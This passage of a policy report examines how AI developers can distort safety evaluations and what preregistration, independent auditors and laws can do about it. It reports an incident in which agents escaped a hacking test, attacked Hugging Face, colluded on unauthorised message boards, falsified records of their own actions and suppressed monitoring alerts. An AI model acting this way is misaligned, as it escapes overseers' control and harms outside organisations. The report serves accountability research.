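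OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio recommended a harder format only after the o3 report came out, so there is no sign that OpenAI chose its format because of the result. But a developer that tried both formats could publish whichever made its new model look less dangerous. If it had registered one format before testing, readers would notice that it had published results from the other.

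Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. If Google had registered a pass mark such as "below the average expert", it would have had to publish that comparison or explain why it had not.

### How an AI test differs from a drug trial

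Hospitals, an ethics committee and usually a regulator have records of a drug company's trial, and researchers such as Chan and colleagues can search them. But the only record of an AI test may be on the developer's own computers.

An AI test can also be very cheap to repeat. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) discusses experiments in which AI models replace human volunteers. Changing the prompt and rerunning such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. To show what this makes possible, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to guess closer to a number they have just seen. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and in some the models' guesses moved away from the number.

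If each version of the evaluation cost ten cents, a researcher could run all 2,430 for $243, whereas nobody could run 2,430 versions of an antidepressant trial with 440 patients each. The researcher could then publish any one of them, or pick three that agreed and present them as a check on each other.

Registration is easy to fake because AI evaluations are quick and inexpensive to run. Suppose a developer runs a safety test and dislikes the result. Within twenty minutes, it could reword the prompt, get a better result, register the new prompt and run the "official" test. The registry entry would be accurate, even though the developer already knew what result to expect. Outsiders can't tell when an AI test began, whereas a drug company that registers a trial late risks being caught because hospitals know when they enrolled the first patient.

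This is a bigger problem for some tests than for others. Vaccaro thinks ordinary benchmarks leave less room for such searches because the questions and scoring are fixed. A long hacking test can take days and a lot of computing power, so a company would find it harder to run hundreds of versions.

Of all AI evaluations, experiments that measure how much a model helps people are the most like drug trials. Researchers recruit participants and choose at random who gets the model, so at least the participants know that the study took place. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for these studies and sets a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. It also recommends "pinning" the model version, which means keeping everyone on the same one, because a company may update its model partway through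 a study, a problem that drug trials rarely have. Trial registration would suit these experiments better than other AI evaluations, but STREAM's criteria don't apply to them.

Developers keep training a model until shortly before release, so a result from March may not hold for the version that goes on sale in April. A registry therefore has to identify the version tested and link each entry to earlier ones. A drug company can publish its whole protocol, but publishing AI test questions about pathogens might help an attacker and would let developers train on them.

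Vaccaro calls on conferences, journals and funding agencies to make preregistration standard. That could work for academics, as it did for drug trials in 2005. But a developer publishes its own system card, so no editor can reject it.

### Registering a test for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a protocol meant to stop "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Researchers often use AI models to label data, and someone who dislikes the labels can secretly reword the prompt and try again. Under the protocol, the researcher uses existing models to settle the procedure, then preregisters it with a rule for which future models qualify. The official result comes from the first qualifying model released afterwards. The researcher can't have tried the procedure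 on that model before preregistering, because it hadn't been released.

The three researchers tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, AI models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 reviews of scientific papers. The reviews dated from 2020, before capable chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were written by AI. In the other, the models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. A dishonest researcher might want to find that AI wrote some of the reviews, or to find fewer calories on the second day and credit a new diet.

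They tried 11 configurations, meaning combinations of prompts and settings, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They counted a "hack" if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. The mitigation rate is the share of these hacks that failed when they used the same configuration on the next model:

mitigation rate = hacks that failed on the next model / all hacks that had a next model

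| | Reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Hacks that also worked on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Share of all valid model-configuration pairs that produced a hack | 12% | 24% |

The last row, counted from their published results, makes the food-diary figure less impressive. A configuration that worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, barely more often than a randomly chosen configuration. Tossing a coin for each of the 100 pairs would give at least 53% about 31% of the time. Many of these hacks were therefore probably luck, and repeating the test on new diaries would also have exposed them. In the review task, hacks carried over about twice as often as expected by chance, so some prompts do mislead several models, though the protocol still stopped most of the hacks.

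Thomas and colleagues also applied the protocol to their own experiment, which they preregistered on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, failed on Grok. However, four other combinations of task and configuration that had stayed below the threshold on GPT-5.4 crossed it on Grok. The new model could therefore still produce false results, even though preregistration prevented the researchers from choosing them.

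The protocol worked fairly well even against a more cunning researcher. If the researcher registered the configuration with the strongest effect, or the one that had worked most often so far, at least 60% of hacks still failed. With models from only one company, at least half failed, though some of those samples were tiny. The protocol also didn't hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was more often the one with fewer calories, the next model found the difference about as often as rerunning the same model did. Someone who registered on a random day would have waited about two weeks on average for the next eligible model.

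Thomas and colleagues designed this protocol for researchers who use AI models as measuring tools, but an outside tester could also use it to test for dangerous capabilities. METR, for instance, could register a hacking test today and apply it to the next model OpenAI releases. The protocol offers much less protection when OpenAI registers its own test, because it can test its next model privately for weeks or months before anyone else has it.

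A fixed procedure is also riskier in a safety test. If a prompt meant to draw out a real ability to hack stops working on a new model, the model will look safer than it is. The same failure is good news when the prompt had been producing a false effect. The check on real effects doesn't rule out this problem, because a model needs far less elicitation to compare two food diaries than to break into a network.

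### Flexibility, workload and secrecy

Evaluators can register the amount of effort they will put into prompting instead of the exact prompts, because they don't know the best prompt for a model until they have worked with it. The network's guide makes the same point, and adds that a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model could do. The registry entry would give the number of engineers, the days and the computing budget, and the team would freeze its prompts before the official run. Trying many prompts isn't misconduct, but readers should know about it, and Vaccaro would also have researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried before they registered.

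A team that registers its tests can still run as many extra ones as it likes, so registration needn't make it ignore a danger that nobody foresaw. A rigid plan could have that effect, and Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 for dropping tests specified in advance. Vaccaro wants papers to label which analyses were planned (confirmatory) and which were not (exploratory). If a model does something alarming halfway through a test, the team should investigate and publish what it finds as an unplanned result. But it shouldn't replace an alarming planned result with a reassuring unplanned one.

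Developers run some automated tests on many versions of a model during training, so registering every test would bury the few important entries among thousands of routine ones. A registry could cover only the tests used to make decisions under the company's safety framework, with at least one entry for every danger the framework tracks. Outsiders would then notice if the entry for biological weapons, for example, was missing. A company could still avoid registering tests for a danger by removing that danger from its framework, as OpenAI did with mass manipulation, but it would have to do so publicly.

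Secrecy is easier to deal with. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company leave sensitive details out of its report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body. The same approach could work for a registry. The entry could also use a code name for an unreleased model until its release, so that rivals aren't alerted to it.

### An example entry

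Here is what a hypothetical company might register for a hacking test in which the model has to capture hidden flags.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this model need the stronger safeguards against hacking in our safety framework? |
| Model version | The version we intend to release, identified by a digital fingerprint, tested with its refusals and filters removed |
| Earlier results | Two earlier versions solved 14 and 17 of our 50 practice tasks |
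| Test | 100 new tasks, which an outside custodian chooses and keeps secret |
| Number of runs | One official round, with five attempts at each task |
| Elicitation budget | Two engineers for 20 working days and $100,000 of computing, the same as for our main coding test; practice tasks only |
| Primary outcome | Number of tasks solved in at least one of the five attempts |
| Pass mark | 39 or fewer |
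| Decision rule | At 40 or more, we add the stronger safeguards before release. We repeat the test only if we retrain the model, under a new entry linked to this one |
| Faulty attempts | The custodian repeats any attempt that crashes, before we see the scores. Flags captured by an unexpected route count as solved |
| Sealed details | Tasks, final prompts and software tools |
| Publication deadline | The day of release or 60 days after the last attempt, whichever is earlier |

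Some of these choices are cautious, such as counting any success in five attempts and testing the model without its safeguards. The deadline applies even if the company never releases the model, since its own staff may be using it.

The pass mark allows for chance variation in the score. Suppose the company is most worried about a model that could solve half of all tasks of this kind. On 100 randomly chosen tasks, such a model would solve fewer than 40 only about 2% of the time. The margin might be too small if the engineers did a poor job of elicitation, but the entry shows readers how much effort they made.

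A fingerprint also lets the company keep a document sealed and prove later that the document hasn't changed. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program computes from the document, and nobody can recover the text from it. The company publishes the fingerprint on the day it registers and gives the document to the custodian, who can later confirm that the two still match.

### Trying to cheat the entry

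Suppose the company tests ten equally capable versions in private and picks the one with the best result. Each version can truly solve 45% of such tasks, so all of them should get the stronger safeguards. Each version would wrongly pass a single test of 100 random tasks about 13% of the time. If the company tests all ten, each on a fresh set of tasks, at least one will pass about 76% of the time.

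A public entry alone would not reveal private tests of several versions, because the company could register the version with the lowest score and report that score as the only one. The custodian's secret tasks remove most of the benefit of picking the lowest scorer even if nobody discovers the private tests, since a version that scored low by luck is back to a 13% chance of passing on new tasks. If one version really is worse at hacking, the company may choose it, but the fingerprint then requires the company to release that same version.

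Registration makes it harder to move the pass mark. If a model solves 43 tasks and the system card gives the pass mark as 45 or fewer, anyone who checks the registry will see that the original mark was 39 or fewer. Someone has to check, and COMPare's experience with medical journals suggests that this should be a paid job.

A company could cheat by raising the mark before registering. It might learn from a private test that the model solves about 43 tasks and then enter a mark of 45. Readers could see that the mark was higher than in the entry for the previous model, but they couldn't tell what the company knew when it set the mark. The field for earlier results helps a little, because to hide the private test the company would have to leave it out of a signed record instead of simply staying silent.

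Hiding a result becomes much less attractive once the registry entry is public, because after the deadline everyone can see that the company ran the test or at least planned to. In Dye's model, investors who know that a result exists will assume the worst about a silent company. The company might claim that it cancelled the test or that a newer version made the result irrelevant, so the registry should require a final report on every entry, including cancelled ones. These measures work only for tests that the company registers.

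| What the company does | Public entry alone | With secure run logs | With an outside custodian for the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the best of ten private tests | Misses it | Catch it if the tests ran on logged computers | Removes most of the benefit |
| Reports a different pass mark from the registered one | Catches it, if someone compares | No further help needed | No further help needed |
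| Learns the score, then registers an easier pass mark | Shows a change from the last model, but not the reason | Catch it if the earlier test ran on logged computers | Catches it only if the earlier test used the custodian's tasks |
| Registers a test and withholds the result | Shows that the result is missing | Preserve the result | Keeps a copy of the result |
| Never registers the test | Misses it, unless the registry requires an entry | Catch it if the test ran on logged computers | Misses it, unless the company used the custodian's tasks |

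### What needs a log or a custodian

An ordinary public web page with reliable dates would be enough to register the pass mark, the decision rule and the deadline. ClinicalTrials.gov already does this for drug trials, and such a page would cost an AI company almost nothing. Recording the number of runs, the elicitation effort and the order of events requires a log that the company can't secretly edit.

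In such a log, the software that runs the evaluations records each run, and every record includes a fingerprint of the one before. If the company deletes record 57, record 58 no longer matches what comes before it. The company also sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider each day, so that it can't rebuild the whole chain later. An auditor could then count how many times the company ran the hacking test and see whether any runs came before the registration. The main weakness is that an engineer can copy the model and the tasks to a computer that doesn't write to the log. Running a large model this way takes a lot of hardware, but a developer already has enough.

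Someone outside the company therefore needs to hold the tasks, at least for the few tests that decide whether it may release a model. NIST has started something similar on a small scale. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 the agency began testing models on data their developers can't see. The programme starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so it doesn't yet cover the dangers in a typical safety framework. NIST's stated purpose is to stop test data from leaking into training.

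The custodian should also run the official test or watch the company run it, because otherwise the company could save the tasks and practise on them. To run the test, the custodian would need a copy of the model without its safeguards, or a secure way to use that version on the company's computers, which developers may be reluctant to allow. The custodian would also have to replace its tasks regularly, and good hacking tasks are expensive.

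Ownership of the tasks also matters. Epoch AI could not have been this kind of custodian for all of FrontierMath, because OpenAI could see most of the solutions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies should not be owned by those companies or accept payment that depends on their findings. A custodian who chooses the tasks and keeps the only sealed copy of the results would need at least as much independence.

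## Outside testers and legal penalties for misleading reports

An outside tester or custodian helps only if it will report results the company dislikes. That is hard to rely on when the company chooses the tester, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Pollution auditors and credit rating agencies often work under this arrangement, and economists have measured how it affects their reports. Laws against misleading claims can also deter a company from distorting its results, though they often allow it to say nothing.

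### Auditors who want to be hired again

Suppose a tester earns $500,000 a year from one developer. A mild report gives the tester a 90% chance of getting next year's contract, and a harsh one gives it a 50% chance. The harsh report then costs the tester an expected $200,000, even if nobody at the developer asks for a better result. A tester that plans to be lenient can also charge less, because it can test less thoroughly.

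*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Other differences between the agencies could have contributed, so an experiment would be stronger evidence. Duflo and colleagues ran one in the Indian state of Gujarat.

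### A pollution experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

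The researchers and the regulator tested a different system in an experiment that included all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Pay | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
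| Checks | Very little oversight | Another team repeated a random 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors, up to 52,500 for the most accurate half |

The researchers also sent teams without warning to some plants under the old system to check how honestly its auditors reported. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the teams found 59% over it. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while only 19% of the teams' readings fell in that range.

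Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the firms' incentives, not just from more honest firms joining the new system.

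The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. They had good reason to take an honest report seriously, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat checks. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had its own effect.

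### Choosing and paying AI evaluators

AI developers usually choose their outside testers and negotiate the terms in private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that use non-public information. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports and 21 AI governance frameworks. They found that only three of the reports described the testers' background and that most of the frameworks lacked guidance on how to report an audit.

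Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and to work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. A company could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

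The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much an audit can prove. At level 1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 requires more access to private information and covers the company as a whole, including models that only its staff use. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers.

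Auditors would also need oversight, and Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect and discipline accounting firms. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They would gain from a larger market for audits, but they also know from experience what developers refuse to show.

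Nobody has repeated the Gujarat experiment with AI evaluators, but an industry body could adapt its system by charging every developer a fee, assigning testers at random and having another team repeat a fifth of the tests. If a tester distorted all ten results in a report, the second team would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of them. If the tester distorted only one, the chance would be 20%, so deterring it would require a larger penalty.

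Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can test a model for dangerous abilities, and a biology specialist can't easily replace a specialist in deception. AI testing also has no equivalent of a standard pollution measurement. Two honest testers may get different scores because one is better at eliciting the model's abilities, and a bonus for matching scores could encourage both to stop testing early. A bonus for finding a dangerous ability that the other team missed might work better, since the team that missed it could then confirm that the model has it.

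### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) disclosed the terms of the study in unusual detail.

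| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Payment | None from OpenAI, under METR's usual policy, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, about a period that OpenAI set as 26 June to 13 July |
| Time | Six days on site over three visits; the original plan was two days |
| Access | About 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents used; no use of the model behind about 95% of the agents |
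| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |

The most serious limit was the scope of the outside researchers' work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events happened. The scope left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company investigated. A regulator or shareholder trying to judge OpenAI's management would want answers to those questions.

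OpenAI also chose the data. It first provided about 285 records, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it added 1,196 more, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in their records. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This was a useful check on the company's selection, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat.

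The three investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and taking the agents' side too readily, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

The investigators had agreed to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed important information without their being able to describe the removal. They wrote that it had not. OpenAI did limit them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. It also commented on the draft, which led them to change some of the emphasis and tone.

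Readers disagreed about the terms. One commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent, because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved inadequate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately calls the investigators' work a "third-party assessment of the model behavior".

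The investigators don't seem to have been lenient on the questions they could answer. They reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had learned to falsify records of their own actions. But OpenAI had a veto over the scope, which may matter more than a veto over the text. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had argued before the investigation that independent researchers should investigate serious incidents, or at least review the company's investigation. The scope excluded a review of OpenAI's own investigation.

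Refusing payment, as METR does, solves only part of the problem. An unpaid tester still needs access to the next model and may worry that a harsh report will end that access. A law or long-term contract that guaranteed access would remove this worry.

### Lies, half-truths and silence

American securities law prohibits fraud in the sale of shares in both listed and private companies. The main rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, covers false statements of material facts and omissions that make a statement misleading. Investors who sue under it must also show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them a loss.

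Suppose a company runs five hacking tests, and its model crosses the company's own danger threshold on two. How the law treats the company's public statement depends heavily on the wording.

| What the company tells investors | Likely treatment under Rule 10b-5, if the result is material |
|---|---|
| "The model stayed below our threshold on every test" | False |
| "We tested for hacking and found no cause for concern" | Misleading half-truth |
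| "We believe our safeguards are adequate", when nobody has tested them | Possibly a misleading opinion |
| "Safety is our top priority" | Usually too vague to count |
| Nothing | Usually lawful |

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of SEC Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if the missing fact is material. The Court distinguished silence from half-truths by comparing a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert. A developer that leaves biological tests out of its system card may therefore face less legal risk under this provision than one that publishes the three best results out of five and calls the model low-risk.

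A company can also mislead with an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Court explained that a reasonable investor expects some basis for an opinion, so a company that says it believes it is obeying the law may mislead investors if it never asked a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a developer should test its model before saying it believes the model is safe.

Courts call vague promotion "puffery" and assume that reasonable investors ignore it. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a shareholder suit against the insurer Cigna because the company's statements about its commitment to obeying regulations were too generic. Specific claims are riskier. Shareholders sued the coal company Massey Energy after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, alleging that it had published false accident rates while praising its own safety. The judge let the case proceed, and Massey's new owner settled for $265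 million. Percentages in an AI system card are also specific claims, more like Massey's accident rates than Cigna's generic statements.

A result can be material even if it isn't statistically significant. Matrixx, which made a cold remedy called Zicam, predicted strong sales growth while it had reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports weren't material because there were too few to be statistically significant. In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, because reasonable investors don't wait for statistical significance before they worry. A developer that sees an alarming behaviour in three runs out of 1,000 therefore can't assume that it is immaterial.

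The law is strictest about a prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a company can owe damages for a material error or omission in its registration statement, even if it made an honest mistake. SEC rules also require the statement to describe the company's main risks. If an error in Anthropic's registration statement caused its shares to fall from $83 to $73, buyers of the roughly 980 million shares on offer could claim up to $9.8 billion.

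This strictness applies when a company has the most reason to impress investors. But securities law protects people who buy shares, and a danger to other people is material only if it could also affect the company's value.

### Penalties for exaggerated AI claims

In its AI cases, the SEC has mostly pursued companies that claimed to have AI they didn't have. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that contract workers completed the purchases by hand and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

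These cases are much simpler than an argument about elicitation or the choice of benchmarks. A consumer protection case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against Workado is closer to a misleading evaluation. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text, barely better than a coin toss. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

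The closest example of selective disclosure of a safety test involves Evolv, a listed company that sells AI weapons scanners to schools. The BBC reported in 2022 that the scanner scored highly in a public test report, but that according to a private one it had missed large knives in 42% of 24 attempts. Shareholders sued Evolv in 2024, alleging that it had exaggerated what the scanner could do. The FTC also accused the company of making false claims, and in November 2024 Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts.

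Shareholders have found it harder to win suits over broad claims about a developing technology. In 2024 a judge dismissed a suit alleging that Tesla had overstated the safety and abilities of its self-driving software. No court appears to have decided whether a frontier developer defrauded investors by leaving a bad result out of a system card. Under the current rules, investors would probably need to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

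### State laws and the European code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. When these companies release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments under that framework, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

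SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company may remove trade secrets and security details from its reports, but it must explain the removals and keep the full version for five years. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

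The law specifies little about which tests a company must run. A developer writes its own framework, so it can promise vague tests or omit dangers outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It can also emphasise its best results in a summary if the summary isn't materially misleading.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. Developers above the same revenue threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

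Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on outside checks. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. How well they work will depend largely on who selects and pays the auditors. If developers do both, the audits will have the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where the audited companies chose and paid their own auditors.

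The European Union's Code of Practice does the most to make companies run tests they would rather not run. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI has signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories must assess four dangers: biological and similar weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI must therefore still assess manipulation, even though it stopped tracking it in its Preparedness Framework.

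Under the code, independent outside evaluators must also test the most capable models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The company sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report, including random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test. Because the samples are random, the company can't pick only flattering ones, as it can for a launch post. The public may see only a summary, much as doctors never saw some antidepressant trials that the FDA did.

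Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

### The federal inquiry and California's suit

The FTC is investigating whether AI companies have misled or harmed consumers. According to CBS News, the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. The FTC has not publicly accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law.

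The agency can demand internal documents, so the inquiry could produce better evidence of motives than anything in a system card. The agency doesn't need to prove that a company meant to mislead to show deception. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It typically obtains an order forbidding the conduct and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its experiments and watched them constantly, but that for weeks before the Hugging Face attack it missed or ignored signs that its agents had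 escaped.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published detailed reports, including independent ones, and strengthened its safeguards.

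The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The first allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted only the 80 incidents described below, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 violations and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for marketing pelvic mesh implants without adequately disclosing their risks. An appeals court later reduced that to $302 million, which is still far more than most companies could expect to pay under SB 53.

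Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Florida had made a similar accusation in June, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. Its Attorney General alleged that they had prioritised "speed to market and commercial gain" and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Neither state has yet proved its allegations, and a wish to grow could come from competition for users as easily as from investors. Internal documents from the cases may show which mattered more.

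### When liability discourages candour

California's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings.

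Companies also take a risk when they withhold information. According to Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), Bonta said OpenAI had told his investigators about 80 incidents in which its models escaped its control and got into other organisations' systems and sites, but he criticised the company for not providing the details he had asked for. OpenAI may have feared helping the state build its case, or may not have had the details ready.

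Research on ordinary companies suggests that the threat of lawsuits can lead them to disclose more, but being sued can lead them to disclose less. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, argued that managers announce bad earnings early partly because shareholders might otherwise sue them for hiding the news. But Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, found that companies disclosed less after shareholders had sued them. Managers who fear a suit may be more open about news that will come out anyway, but those who have been sued learn that anything they publish can be used against them.

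Safety results are especially prone to this second effect because many would never become public unless the company published them. Suppose publishing an alarming result would add $20 million to a company's expected legal costs, and leaving it out would risk a $1 million fine under SB 53. A company that cares only about money would leave the result out even if it were certain to be fined.

One solution is to penalise companies less for problems they voluntarily disclose than for problems they hide. American pilots who report an accidental violation to a system run by NASA within ten days usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that the auditors follow established practices. Such protection could cover testing and reporting without excusing the underlying harm. If OpenAI's agents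 damage another company's servers, that company should be able to claim compensation even if OpenAI published a report.

### Which distortions each measure can reach

| Measure | Tests not run | Results selected | Reports withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tester whom the developer doesn't choose or pay | Reaches them if the tester sets the scope | Strong, if another team repeats some tests | Strong, if the developer has no veto |
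| Securities law | Weak | Reaches half-truths | Weak, except in a prospectus or other required filing |
| Consumer protection law | Weak, unless the company claimed to have run the test | Reaches misleading claims | Weak |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Reach tests that the company's own framework promises | Bar misleading statements but accept summaries | Require a report, with small fines |
| SB 315's audits, from 2028 | Depends on the auditor's scope and independence | Depends on the auditor's access to full results | May uncover missing reports |
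| EU Code of Practice | Names four dangers to assess | Gives the regulator detailed results | Requires a report to the regulator, but the public may see only a summary |

Selective reporting is the easiest distortion to penalize, because a court can compare what a company published with its internal records. A prosecutor or shareholder still needs to get those records, which usually takes a scandal or a whistleblower. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, so they may be more willing to reveal what a system card left out.

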